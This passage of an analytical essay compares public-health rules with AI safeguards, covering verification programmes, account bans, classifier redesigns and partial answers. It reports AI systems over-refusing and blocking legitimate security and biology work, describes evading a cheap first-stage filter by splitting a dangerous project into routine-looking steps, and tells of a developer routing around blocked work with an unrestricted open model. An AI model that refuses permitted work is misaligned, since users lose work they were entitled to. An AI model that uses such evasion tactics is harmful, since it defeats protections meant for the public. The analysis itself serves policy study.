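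Under indoor smoking bans, a smoker who wanted a cigarette could still step outside, and the people who gained most, such as bar staff, were in the same room as the smokers. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (Capewell and Graham, 2010) reports that after Scotland's 2006 ban, hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. The fall was about the same in every social group. The true effect may be smaller, since Michelle Sims and colleagues found that England's 2007 ban reduced emergency admissions for heart attacks by only 2.4%.

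### Which rules people accept

*Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies of public attitudes to measures on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Of the 105 that measured how many people supported particular policies, 99 found that a majority favoured some kind of intervention, so outright hostility to public health measures was rare.

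Support depended heavily on how intrusive the measure was. People preferred warning labels and education campaigns to taxes, and restrictions on businesses to restrictions on individuals. In one British poll, 82% supported labels on alcoholic drinks and 45% supported a minimum price. There was good evidence that a minimum price would reduce drinking, but none that labels would. Diepeveen and colleagues concluded that the most acceptable measures are often the least effective.

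People also supported restricting others' behaviour more than their own. Non-smokers supported tobacco controls more than smokers did, and in most studies regular drinkers were less willing than others to accept intrusive controls on alcohol. Self-interest is one explanation, though people who had been harmed by smoking or drinking, or knew more about the harm, also tended to favour restrictions. Measures to protect children had strong support almost everywhere.

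Support for smoking restrictions usually grew after governments introduced them, and it grew more among smokers than among others. According to the review, this may be because people adjust their opinions to match what they are already doing, or because they prefer whatever arrangement is in place. Neither explanation requires them to have noticed any benefit. But in repeated surveys in Canada, the United States and Australia, support for intrusive alcohol controls fell over time, so people do not always come to like a restriction after living with it.

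Surveys taken after a rule begins also support only limited conclusions, because researchers can ask about a rule several years later only if it is still there. Denmark repealed its fat tax, and Congress repealed the interlock requirement, before anyone could find out whether people would get used to them. The surviving rules may have been more acceptable from the start. Only ten of the 200 studies used an experimental design, so most of these findings are associations that other differences between people or policies could explain.

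### Vaccine passes, fluoride and school vaccines

Some rules have neither collapsed nor won general acceptance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many European countries required people to show a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter restaurants and events. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that these certificates raised vaccine uptake by 13 percentage points in France, about 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer used a different method and also found gains in France and Italy, but no clear effect in Germany. Both teams had to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the certificates.

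The passes may also have reduced trust. Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles surveyed Germans in 2020, before a vaccine was available, and found that fewer people were willing to be vaccinated if the government required it than if it was voluntary. People who distrusted public institutions resisted compulsion more strongly. Schmelz and Bowles warned that a mandate could put off people who would otherwise have volunteered.

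In the countries where passes raised uptake, they evidently persuaded or pressured more people than they put off. But someone can get vaccinated to keep going to restaurants and still resent it, and that resentment may affect what they do next. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared American states that had mandated COVID-19 vaccination with states that had banned such mandates, and found that uptake of boosters and flu vaccines was lower than expected in the states with mandates. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two groups of states differ politically in many other ways.

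Austria went beyond COVID passes and made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022. The government suspended the law in March, before imposing any fines, and abandoned it in June. By then the milder Omicron variant was dominant, and ministers said the mandate was no longer proportionate.

Italy's experience with childhood vaccines was better. From 2017 the government kept unvaccinated children out of kindergarten and fined the parents of unvaccinated schoolchildren up to €500. Giubilini and Savulescu, who favour compulsion, report that 87.2% of two-year-olds had received a first dose of the measles vaccine at the end of 2016, and that coverage was 92.2% at age three a year later. Some of those children would have been vaccinated in that year without the law. Coverage among two-year-olds rose by 4.4 points between successive years, which is a fairer comparison, but a publicity campaign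 ran at the same time and may have contributed.

American states have long required vaccines for school but differ in whom they excuse. California abolished exemptions for personal beliefs after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland. The share of kindergarten pupils with all their required vaccines rose from about 90% in 2014–15 to nearly 96% two years later. Medical exemptions also rose, which suggests that some parents obtained those instead.

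Elsewhere, the rules have loosened. A federal court made Mississippi accept religious exemptions in 2023, and West Virginia's governor ordered the same in January 2025, which led to lawsuits. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all of the state's school vaccine mandates. Nationally, 3.6% of kindergartners had an exemption in the 2024–25 school year, the highest share on record. The mandates had been in place for decades, and most parents had grown up with them.

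People can't taste the fluoride added to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, and they don't have to change any habits. But fluoridation has provoked objections since American cities began it in 1945, because people who drink tap water can't easily avoid it. Capewell and Graham note that it has narrowed the gap in tooth decay between rich and poor. The average benefit has shrunk since fluoride toothpaste became common, though. A 2024 Cochrane review estimated that fluoridation prevents about a quarter of a decayed tooth per child.

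As the benefit has fallen, worries about side effects have had more influence. This is close to Rose's worry about the ratio of benefit to risk in mass prevention. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program linked lower IQ in children to fluoride at more than twice the level American utilities aim for, but said it could not tell whether the American level had any such effect. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. Calgary, in Canada, stopped fluoridation in 2011, and children's teeth then got worse. The city started again in 2025 after residents voted for it.

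### What separates the outcomes

The table below compares the main measures on features that might explain what happened to them.

| Measure | What people noticed | Who gained most | Evidence while the rule was in dispute | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | A car that would not start | The wearer | Belt use doubled, then declined | Congress banned the requirement after 14 months |
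| US helmet laws | A helmet on every ride | The rider | Strong | Most states repealed or narrowed them |
| Danish fat tax | Higher food prices | The eater | None on health | Parliament repealed it after 15 months |
| US seat-belt laws | A small effort and an occasional fine | The wearer | Strong | Nearly every state kept them |
| Irish smoking ban | Having to smoke outside | Staff and other customers | Strong on the harm of smoke | Lasting support, even from many smokers |
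| Water fluoridation | Nothing | Children, especially poor ones | Strong at first, weaker now | Still in dispute |

Backlash seems more likely when a burden is easy to notice, as with the interlock and the price of butter. But the burden of fluoridation is hard to notice, and people have fought over it for 80 years. Hiding a restriction may even make people more suspicious once they learn of it.

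The smoking ban did better than helmet laws partly because it protected other people, a distinction Jeffords made in the Senate. But Americans also accepted seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer, and support for requiring school vaccines has weakened even though they protect classmates. Appealing to other people's safety helps a rule's supporters, but it doesn't guarantee success.

Good evidence is even less of a guarantee that a measure will last. Helmet laws had at least as many studies behind them as any other measure in the table, and each repeal led to another study, but the laws were still repealed. Evidence mattered more in Denmark, where the lack of it left the tax with few defenders. This fits the experiments in which telling people that a policy works changed support by only a few points.

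Time helped in several cases. Irish smokers had more than a year's notice of the ban, British drivers had a decade of debate, and American states could introduce weak seat-belt laws and tighten them later. Opponents can also use the time to organise, as the motorcyclists did. How the burden is spread may matter more. Almost everyone rides in a car, so no separate group saw itself as the target of seat-belt laws, whereas helmet laws affected a minority with clubs, magazines and a strong shared identity.

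These explanations are untested. They rest on a handful of cases that are famous because of how they ended, and it is easy to find a reason for an outcome one already knows. Local politics could also account for much of the difference in outcomes. American helmet laws lost federal support after an election changed control of Congress, while seat-belt laws gained it through a bargain over air bags. With a different Congress or a different bargain, helmet laws might have fared better than seat-belt laws, as they did in Britain.

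### How AI safeguards differ

The interlock resembles an AI filter more than the other measures do. It worked automatically on every trip and made no distinction between a dangerous journey and a car idling in the drive. Its designers had also tested it too little on the people who would have to use it. Owners disabled it by cutting the wires, much as some users look for jailbreaks.

AI users, though, can avoid a safeguard more easily than drivers could by cutting wires. Nearly every new American car in 1974 had an interlock, so annoyed drivers wrote to Congress, but a user annoyed by one chatbot can open another in seconds. The closest parallel is the Danes who bought their butter in Germany. They avoided the tax but also missed its health benefit, and Danish shops lost the sales. If a filter drives people to a model with weaker safeguards, the company loses customers and the public may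 lose some of the protection. But the filter still works if the few dangerous users can't get equally good help elsewhere.

AI companies can also change rules much faster than governments can. Removing the interlock took an act of Congress, while Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch. This speed lets a company fix a filter before resentful users start to campaign against it. But a company can tighten a rule just as quickly, without anything like the year of notice Ireland gave. Some ChatGPT users found out about OpenAI's rerouting mid-conversation. People may also find it hard to get used to a restriction that changes every few weeks, and if they learn that complaining loosens it, they have a reason to keep complaining.

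AI safeguards also differ from public health measures in who sets them. A parliament that repeals a health measure has to answer to voters, who include the people the measure protects. A company hears mostly from customers, and the strangers protected by a weapons filter can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription. Commercial pressure therefore tends to favour looser safeguards, except where a government or the fear of a scandal pushes the other way. Outside researchers could study shop sales in Denmark without the government's permission, but most of the data on what a filter blocks belongs to the company that runs it.

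These differences also make it harder to tell whether users have come to accept a safeguard. Irish smokers could not easily leave Ireland, so most of those who had objected to the smoking ban were still there when researchers interviewed smokers again afterward. But users who leave because of a filter drop out of the company's surveys, so approval among those who remain could rise even if nobody changed their mind.

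## Restricting everyone or only high-risk users and requests

A safeguard that applies to everyone can drive away customers who pose no danger, so AI companies have a reason to restrict only risky people or requests. Doctors have faced the same choice for decades, and their experience helps explain when targeting works.

### Heart disease and dementia

In Rose's day, doctors typically chose whom to treat by one measurement. They prescribed a cholesterol-lowering drug to people whose cholesterol was above a set level, even though many of them were otherwise at low risk. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, pointed out that doctors had since started combining age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol in one formula and treating people whose overall risk was high. They argued that researchers should therefore re-evaluate Rose's preference for the population strategy.

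Donna Zulman and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2008 by simulating more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. A mild measure for everyone prevented about 750,000 heart attacks and similar events over five years. Treating the quarter of people with the highest LDL cholesterol prevented 790,000, while treating the quarter with the highest overall risk prevented 1.56 million. A stronger measure for everyone prevented 1.87 million, but 62 people had to take part for each event prevented, compared with 19 when treatment was targeted by overall risk.

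If treatment did even slight harm, the advantage of targeting grew considerably, because universal treatment exposed four times as many people to that harm. Making the risk formula less accurate reduced the advantage only modestly.

Dementia is much harder to predict. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, applied five published risk models to about 30,000 people from Norfolk, England, who were aged 40 to 79 when they joined the study. Health records showed who developed dementia over the next 29 years. The 20% of people ranked at highest risk by the best model accounted for 31.9% of later cases. Even in the highest-risk groups, more than three-quarters of people never developed dementia. One cutoff identified 86% of future cases, but only by classing 68.5% of the population as high-risk.

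If a treatment halved the risk for that top fifth, it would prevent about 16% of all cases. A measure applied to everyone would prevent as many cases if it lowered each person's risk by 16%.

The models may be slightly better than these results suggest. The Norfolk data lacked some of the information they use, such as how socially active people were, and Walsh and colleagues assessed each person only once. High-risk people were also more likely to die during the study, so some may have died before developing dementia. Still, a model would have to be far better for targeting to become the main way of reducing dementia.

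Critics have also objected that population measures widen inequality, because better-off people benefit from them more easily. Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that this depends on how much a measure requires people to do for themselves. A campaign about healthy eating mostly helps people who have the time and money to act on it, while fluoridated water protects people without any effort on their part.

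Targeting therefore works best when a test can pick out a small group that accounts for much of the harm, and when the measure burdens everyone it covers. A universal measure works best when prediction is poor and taking part requires almost no effort. AI misuse fits neither case well, because companies predict it badly, which favours restricting everyone, but the restrictions have side effects, which favours targeting. A filter requires nothing of users, but McLaren's point suggests that an exemption people have to apply for will mostly help those who have the time and the right documents.

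### Verified security professionals

The most developed exceptions are for computer security. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access since October 2026. The middle level is for "red teams", which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
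| Examples of work unlocked | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on power grids and similar systems |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid account and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and declares that it has certain security controls, such as replacing its account keys at least every seven days. Red Team applicants also have to show that they do this work professionally. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for a client. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

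Approval removes only some restrictions. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, attacks that knock services offline and several other activities, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. In an approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic limited the recipient to the uses described in the application and said it would monitor the account and could withdraw approval.

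OpenAI took a similar route. In February, it announced stronger safeguards for all users and a trial of easier access for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Two months later, it added further levels of access (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Anyone who passes the basic identity check gets existing models that interfere less with security work. People at the highest levels can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse software without seeing its source code.

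Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria and automated checks instead. These would make decisions more consistent, but OpenAI would still choose the criteria.

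Neither company gives a total number of members in its description of its programme. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this was a goal. Anthropic says it has extended Project Glasswing, an earlier arrangement that gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. To judge how well verification works, outsiders would also need to know how many legitimate users the companies turned down and how many never applied.

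### Verified biologists

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and initially limited access to organisations in the United States. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the programme as invite-only in September 2026 and noted that a company couldn't get biology access just by paying more. Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

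OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing that program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

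An independent security researcher can apply to Anthropic with a passport, but an independent biologist could not meet OpenAI's affiliation requirement. OpenAI's rule is probably stricter because a company can often recover from a hack, but nobody can recall a virus once it starts to spread. The rule also relies on institutions to supervise their staff through biosafety committees and laboratory rules, which someone working alone doesn't have.

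### Estimating a user's age

Age prediction sorts users without requiring them to apply. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, when they are usually active and how they use the service. If it is unclear whether someone is an adult, OpenAI applies the rules for under-18s. An adult wrongly placed under those rules can regain full access by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

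The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, leaving them without the protection intended for them. The figure doesn't cover adults wrongly restricted as minors, and OpenAI gave no rate for that error when it launched the system. Applying the stricter rules in doubtful cases protects more minors but also restricts more adults.

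A selfie can't always establish someone's age. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, the more accurate programs were wrong by about three years on average on one set of visa photographs. Someone aged 19 could easily appear to be 16, and would then need an identity document. Security researchers applying for trusted access have a harder task, because they have to convince a company of the purpose of their work, which identity documents don't record.

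### Banning accounts

A company can also judge an account by its behaviour over time, which may reveal a dangerous project that no single request would, and ban the account if it finds one. Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025.

About 3.3% of appeals therefore succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken may be different. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won, only 1,700 bans would have been mistaken. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, the number would be about 47,000. Spammers with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, so the second figure looks too high. But some innocent people may have given up, and reviewers may have upheld some mistaken bans.

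A wrongful ban is also much worse than a false positive from a classifier, because the user loses the whole service instead of one answer. But determined attackers can open another account. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts.

Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they burden more people. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that Anthropic may use such checks to enforce its terms and investigate fraud. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses Persona, which some users have criticised for how long it keeps data and its links to the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that its contracts let Persona use this data only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student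 cards or digital driving licences, so some honest people may have no suitable document.

### Reserving costly checks for risky requests

Another approach is to judge the request instead of the person. Suppose a careful check costs 100 times as much as answering an ordinary request. Applying it to every request would make the service about 100 times as expensive to run, while applying it only to the riskiest one in a thousand would add about 10%. A company could afford slow human review or a second, more cautious model for those few requests, and users making other requests would hardly notice.

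Reserving careful checks for the riskiest requests requires a first check that uses little compute, and any risky request it misses never gets a careful check. An attacker can exploit this by dividing a dangerous project into steps that each look routine.

Companies can also target high-risk requests by restricting some tasks while allowing related ones. Fable 5.1 can look for weaknesses in software, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted, but it still passes requests to write exploits for those weaknesses to a weaker model. Anthropic said that this and other changes would cut interruptions from its hacking safeguards by about 60% in an average Claude Code session. Users didn't have to prove their identity to benefit. But the change also helps some attackers, because finding a weakness is the first step of an attack, and the remaining restriction still blocks some defenders who need a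 working exploit to show that a weakness is real.

### When the dangerous person can cheat

Screening AI users is harder than screening patients in one respect, because attackers can read the criteria and change how they present themselves. Patients may lie about how much they drink, but their diseases don't change symptoms to avoid detection. A criminal group could register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and apply for Red Team Access. An intelligence service could do this more convincingly. Identity checks are therefore likely to stop casual misuse more reliably than misuse by the well-resourced groups whose interest in biology worried Anthropic.

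Approval makes an account more attractive to thieves, who may find it easier to steal an approved account than to qualify for one. This is probably why Anthropic requires strict security from participants. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived account keys.

These risks don't make exemptions a bad idea, but they limit how freely a company can grant them. In the invented example with 10 million requests, the classifier wrongly flagged 50,000. Suppose verified specialists sent 40,000 of those, and the company exempts these specialists. If each false positive costs a user $2, the exemptions save the specialists $80,000. If letting through a dangerous request does $10,000 of harm on average, the exemptions are worthwhile as long as they let through fewer than eight additional dangerous requests. The limit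 may be lower, because an attacker inside the programme gets more capable help than one outside it.

For the same reason, verified users have to accept more scrutiny than ordinary users in some respects. Anthropic requires members of the cyber programme to let it store their data for safety monitoring, unless their organisation already has an exemption. OpenAI warns that its most permissive models may not be available to customers who want it to keep no records.

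### One developer's complaint

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior product engineer describes what this system is like for someone outside the security profession. After reading that hackers had raised the freezer temperature at an Estonian supermarket, the engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

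The engineer objected to the Cyber Verification Program because it meant waiting several days, handing over a passport or ID card and giving up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. They instead used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, on servers in the European Union. It confirmed the weakness was real, then helped fix it and check the repair.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and organisations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for their own internal work. But even two days is a long wait for a one-line fix. Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require verification, and this engineer's work was very close to that. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against their own services, which is a reasonable question for a defender but one an attacker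 would ask too.

The post also argues that criminals don't apply for approval because they can use models without safeguards. This objection holds in this case, because the safeguard delayed a legitimate repair while an attacker could have used GLM 5.3 to find the same weakness.

Identity checks affect people differently depending on where they work. An employee of a large bank can leave the application to an administrator, while a freelancer has to hand over their own passport. Someone at a small company may have to persuade their employer to apply, because Anthropic accepts only one application per organisation, and it must come from an account owner or administrator. Institutional status also affects price. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a cheaper subscription for scientists, but only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution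 can sign up.

### Prediction that leaves the cause alone

Better prediction may have a disadvantage even when it works. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* examines AI systems that give personal advice about alcohol, tobacco or drugs. It describes an "algorithmic prevention paradox", in which a system gets better at addressing each individual but less able to change the conditions that make the problem common.

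In their article, Christoph Dockweiler and colleagues give the example of a user who lives in a deprived neighbourhood. The system can work out that alcohol is easy to buy there and adjust its advice, but it can't close a shop or change a licensing rule. It treats the neighbourhood as another factor in the user's personal risk. Dockweiler and colleagues also suggest that the visible success of such tools could draw money and attention away from measures on price and availability.

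The paper accepts the objection that social norms and demand may also change if enough people drink less, but replies that the system neither plans for such changes nor measures its success by them. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents the diversion of money and attention as a possibility to test.

The argument against targeting only high-risk people applies to some AI safeguards better than others. Few people would misuse a model to build a weapon, so it's reasonable for a company to focus on those people if it can identify them. The argument applies better to emotional reliance on chatbots. A company can use age prediction to set stricter rules for teenagers, but this doesn't change whatever makes a chatbot encourage attachment in users of any age. A company that got very good at identifying vulnerable users might have less reason to ask whether the product should work differently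 for everyone.

In computer security, the equivalent structural cause is the huge amount of software with unfixed weaknesses. Those weaknesses remain even when a company identifies an attacker, so helping defenders repair them also protects people from attackers whom no company has identified. Programmes for verified defenders can therefore do more than make up for a filter that gets in their way. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. If the money leads to repairs, it will also benefit people who have never used an AI model.

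### A broad default with verified exceptions

Both companies now combine the two strategies. They apply safeguards to everyone and loosen some of them for people they have checked.

This most helps specialists who constantly trigger the filter and work for a recognised organisation. A security team that loses hours to the filter every week can recover most of that time by filling in some forms. If many of the people with a good reason to make alarming requests move to a separate programme, a flag on an ordinary account also becomes more likely to indicate real danger, though it will still usually be wrong.

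Verified exceptions don't help someone the filter wrongly blocks twice a year, because applying would take longer than putting up with the blocks. Anthropic's narrowing of Fable 5's original biology filter did help people whose blood tests and health questions had triggered it, and applying for verification would not have been worth the trouble for them.

The people worst off are those who often run into the safeguards but don't fit any programme. They include independent biologists, developers who only occasionally do security work, and crime writers. Neither the cyber nor the biology programmes cover crime writers. Free users can't join Anthropic's cyber programme. Some foreign laboratories had to wait while American ones used Mythos 5.1.

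Exceptions may also make a company less likely to fix the default. A large security firm that keeps running into a filter has staff who can document the problem and an account manager to complain to. Once exempt, the firm has much less reason to complain about the filter, and the users it still affects are scattered and have little influence. Motorcyclists got helmet laws repealed because they were organised and the laws applied to all of them. If states had exempted members of the biggest motorcycle clubs, the remaining riders would have had a harder time.

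## Lowering the cost to each user while keeping the protection

A verification programme doesn't help someone whom a filter wrongly blocks twice a year, so any relief has to come from changes to the safeguard itself. In the invented example of 10 million requests, the burden consisted of false positives and a fixed overhead for everyone. A more precise classifier produces fewer false positives, more efficient screening reduces the overhead, and a milder response makes each false positive less annoying. A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, which leaves less to filter.

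### Redrawing the line in biology

A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce false positives, but it also lets through more dangerous requests. Retraining takes longer, but it can lower the scores of harmless requests while keeping the scores of dangerous ones high.

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and made new training data from the revised rules. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company also narrowed the safety margin but did not remove it, so some of the remaining false positives are deliberate.

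In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, its app for the public, but by only 7% on its developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both and nothing else changed, biology had caused about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai (67 ÷ 85) and 8% on the developer platform (7 ÷ 85). The revision therefore greatly helped people asking about blood tests but hardly helped software developers, whose interruptions came mostly from other filters.

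Professional biologists also gained little, because the filter still covered their research. In September, Anthropic said that blocks on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine had fallen by 85%.

### What the revised filters miss

Reducing fallbacks helps only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how much it missed. In the invented example, where each false positive costs users $2, cutting 50,000 of them by 85% would save $85,000. If each dangerous request that got through did $10,000 of harm on average, the change would be worthwhile with up to eight extra misses. If the average harm were $100,000, one extra miss would outweigh the saving.

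To measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, a company has to test it on requests already known to be dangerous, because misses in ordinary traffic look like every other unflagged request. Anthropic published a test of this kind for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, which flagged every harmful example. Anthropic also reported that the safeguards resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's had, and that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the category it considers most severe.

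A classifier that flags all 300 test examples could still have a true miss rate as high as 1%, and real attackers will try things that the test leaves out. But a perfect score is still much better evidence than the company published for its biology revision, even though the company considers misuse in biology potentially catastrophic.

### Fewer interruptions for security work

Customers had also complained about the hacking safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a technology company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because such safeguards interrupted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

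Anthropic said in September that its new hacking safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, and that interruptions of any kind in an average Claude Code session also fell by 60%. These are different measures, because part of the improvement came from letting Fable 5.1 look for software weaknesses, which spares users some interruptions even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

The new rules allow such searches in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Developers have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is imperfect because anyone can read open-source code and some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons.

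The classifier seems to have become more accurate as well. In a sample of purely defensive work, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, though more than those on the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. If every new model needs a wider margin, Anthropic will have to keep improving its classifiers just to stop the burden on users from growing.

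### Screening in two stages

Anthropic has measured how much computing power it can save by reserving its more compute-intensive checks for suspicious requests. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier system, from 2025, that checked everything in full and cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic said at the time that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

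The original design used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic replaced these with one that reads each answer together with the request. The single classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the large one. The small classifier checked every exchange and sent the large one only those it flagged as suspicious, about 10%. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the two stages together cost about 0.43 units (⅓ + 0.1 × 1).

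Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the AI model already computes while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no computation to run and forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, so the average computation per exchange fell to about 0.055 units.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
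|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because it only sends an exchange for a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe sent on therefore passed the second check, and the people who sent them would have noticed nothing.

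Staging greatly reduced the computing needed but did little to reduce refusals. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the fall is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the original design, which refused 0.073%. The main improvement came from reading requests and answers together. Adding a first stage hardly changed the refusal rate, and switching to the probe raised it slightly. Staging also accounts for only part of the reduction in computing, because the newer large classifier by itself cut computing to a third.

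Testers found few weaknesses in either system: 13 in 695,000 attempts against the original design and one in 198,000 against the final one. At the original rate, they would have expected 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is therefore modest, but there is no sign that cutting computation by 96.5% weakened the protection.

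Scientists may benefit less than other users. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The second stage can correct some of these mistakes, but the probe's score counts for slightly more than half of the final decision.

The very low refusal rates also depend on narrow rules, which cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses the same two-stage design for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and acknowledges that they still block some harmless work. An efficient classifier can still burden users heavily if its rules are broad.

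### Partial answers

Fallback makes a false positive less burdensome by giving the user a weaker model's answer. OpenAI has tried something similar by limiting what the stronger model says. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to do this.

OpenAI previously trained its models to judge from a request whether the user meant harm, then either answer fully or refuse. Small differences in wording could therefore turn a full answer into a refusal. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

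The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, trains the model to consider whether its own answer would be safe. It can answer in full, give general information without usable details, or decline and suggest an alternative. During training, other AI models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

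Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

OpenAI also changed its rules on illegal activity. Its models used to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for instructions. Under the new rules, they consider whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. They can answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods, which may be all a crime writer needs. They still refuse users who say they intend harm.

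To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
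| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers had not asked the questions themselves, so they may have been more pleased with a partial answer than someone who needed a full one would be. In a separate test scored by an AI model, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point without giving users any of what they asked for. The scoring model also tended to classify some dual-use prompts as malicious, so some of the gain on malicious prompts may have gone to people with legitimate purposes.

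The biology results are more encouraging. On 620 prompts that included harmless questions resembling dangerous ones, the test model trained on safe completions was as safe as the other test model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The scoring model also rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

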